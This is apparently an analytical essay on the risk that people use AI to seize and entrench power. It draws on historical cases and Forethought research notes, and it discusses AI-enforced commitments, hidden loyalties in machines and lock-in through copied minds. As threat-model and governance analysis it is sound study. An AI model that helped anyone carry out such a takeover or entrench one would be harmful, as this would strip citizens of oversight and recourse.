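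Bad information has caused great harm. In 1959 a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple his province's meat deliveries in a year. Officials met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock. Production then collapsed, and the party chief killed himself the following year. An honest AI adviser might have prevented this. But Mao Zedong received honest advice in the summer of 1959, when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people with similar views, and the famine grew worse. A ruler who reacts as Mao did could have his AI retrained to agree with him.

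Even rulers with no plans to seize power may prefer obedient systems. In early 2026 the American government pressed Anthropic, an AI company, to drop limits on how the military could use its models.

Those who expect a secure ruler to behave badly point to how rulers have treated people who could not resist them. Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium, where he had to work with a parliament. During the same years he ruled the Congo as his private possession, and his agents forced villagers to collect rubber by taking hostages and killing people. The comparison is useful because it involves the same man, but it cannot isolate the effect of power, because Leopold wanted money from the rubber and he and his agents were racist towards the Congolese.

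The American government's treaties with Native nations may be a better guide to promises made to people whose labour the winner does not need. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Lakota a reservation that included the Black Hills, and agreed to take none of it unless three-quarters of the adult men consented. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and the government took the hills three years later, after only about a tenth of the men had signed. The government wanted the Lakota's land, had little use for their work, and was in no danger of losing the country to them.

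Even if an AI-enabled ruler were rich enough not to want anyone's land, he could still want his subjects to obey him, admire him or adopt his beliefs, and more wealth would not necessarily satisfy those wants. Althaus, who writes about long-term risks from fanaticism, accepts that contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines. Abundance would also settle many practical disputes. The disagreements left would mostly be about ultimate values, and fanatics may refuse to compromise on those.

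*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* challenges the idea that rulers would improve with time. A sadist may enjoy other people's suffering for its own sake, and a fanatic may consider it morally right to inflict extreme suffering on unbelievers. More time and better information may not change either. The Khmer Rouge had rivals and poor information, but these do not explain why its leaders wanted to abolish money and empty the monasteries.

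### Who would take the opportunity

Even if most people would rule kindly, those who seize power may be different. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a tentative research note by Davidson, argues that people willing to take over are more likely to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. It acknowledges, though, that such people often behave badly because it gets them something, so a ruler might behave better once his power is secure and he has nothing left to gain.

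The evidence on what kinds of people gain power is mixed, and AI could favor worse people. In Anderson and colleagues' study, selfish people's lack of generosity held them back at work, but someone who could take over with machines would need fewer allies. A leader with an automated army would not have to persuade anyone to fight, so he would not need a cause that might restrain him afterwards, as Ulate's election victory restrained Figueres.

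On the other hand, AI could make a takeover so easy that people closer to average would attempt one. A coup leader today risks execution, which deters most people. Forethought suggests that many of those who might seize power with AI are opportunists who would act only if they had a clear opportunity. They might be less ruthless on average than past coup leaders, but Bendahan and colleagues' experiments give little reason to trust ordinary people with that opportunity.

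### AI that enforces promises

AI could also make some promises much more believable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a "commitment technology" that would let countries bind their automated armies to a treaty, or have a third party's AI enforce it. The treaty could hold even if both sides came to regret it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant government could do the same with a constitution. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would then either put the AI in charge of the country or design every military and police system to obey the constitution and consult the AI in disputes. It would store copies of the AI in several places so that nobody could easily destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the original could check that they still had the same goal,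 as if the framers of the American constitution could return to settle arguments about it.

Before the coup, the invented general who has promised an election within twelve months could work with his allies to set the army's machines to obey him for a year and then obey only the winner of the election. This would work like a court that he could not pack or purge, because he would have no force to use if he tried to cancel the vote. He might accept this willingly, because in Myerson's model a leader who can bind himself can recruit supporters more easily.

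The arrangement would have to cover all the armed force the general could use, or he could build a second army. His allies would also need to confirm that the machines had the agreed goal, which means detecting the same kind of hidden loyalty that could help someone seize power. If only the general's own engineers could inspect the machines, the allies would be relying on his word again. The allies would need to secure the agreement before he gained sole control, because afterwards he would have much less reason to let anyone bind him.

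Someone would also have to decide what the promise meant. France's Convention suspended its constitution "until the peace", and an AI enforcing that decree would have had to decide whether the treaties of 1795 counted. Forethought's report discusses several ways to handle such cases. An AI that followed the drafters' private intentions would give them hidden power. One that always deferred to a committee would let the committee take over, and one that relied on its own reading might accept an unforeseen loophole. The report recommends testing the rules in advance against a very large number of unusual cases, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

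### Binding a country to the wrong promise

A bad promise is dangerous if nobody can break it. If machines had enforced collective farming in Vietnam, the Communist leaders could not have abandoned it in the 1980s, even after they saw that it was failing. The Khmer Rouge kept to its programme without such machines, but a foreign army was still able to end it.

Death has also limited how long a ruler's beliefs last, as it did with Mao's commitment to collective farming. Forethought imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, and who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. No successor could have denounced him as Khrushchev did. A religious or political zealot might go further and alter his own mind so that no evidence could change his beliefs. Rulers might also design new generations of people or AI systems to approve of the regime, and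 would then hardly need to watch or punish anyone.

A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to develop the means of staying in power for a hundred. Museveni extended his rule in a similar way, using each term to remove the limit on the next, but he is now in his eighties, and his lifespan still limits his rule.

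The danger is smaller if a binding commitment expires or covers only a few matters. Forethought notes that countries might want AI-enforced treaties that do not last forever. A coalition could have machines enforce its promise to hold an election, but leave policy on land, religion and the economy to whoever wins. This would bind it to the kind of promise that past coalitions most often broke, while later governments could still abandon policies that failed. A fanatical coalition would probably want to fix its programme permanently and avoid any election that could threaten it.
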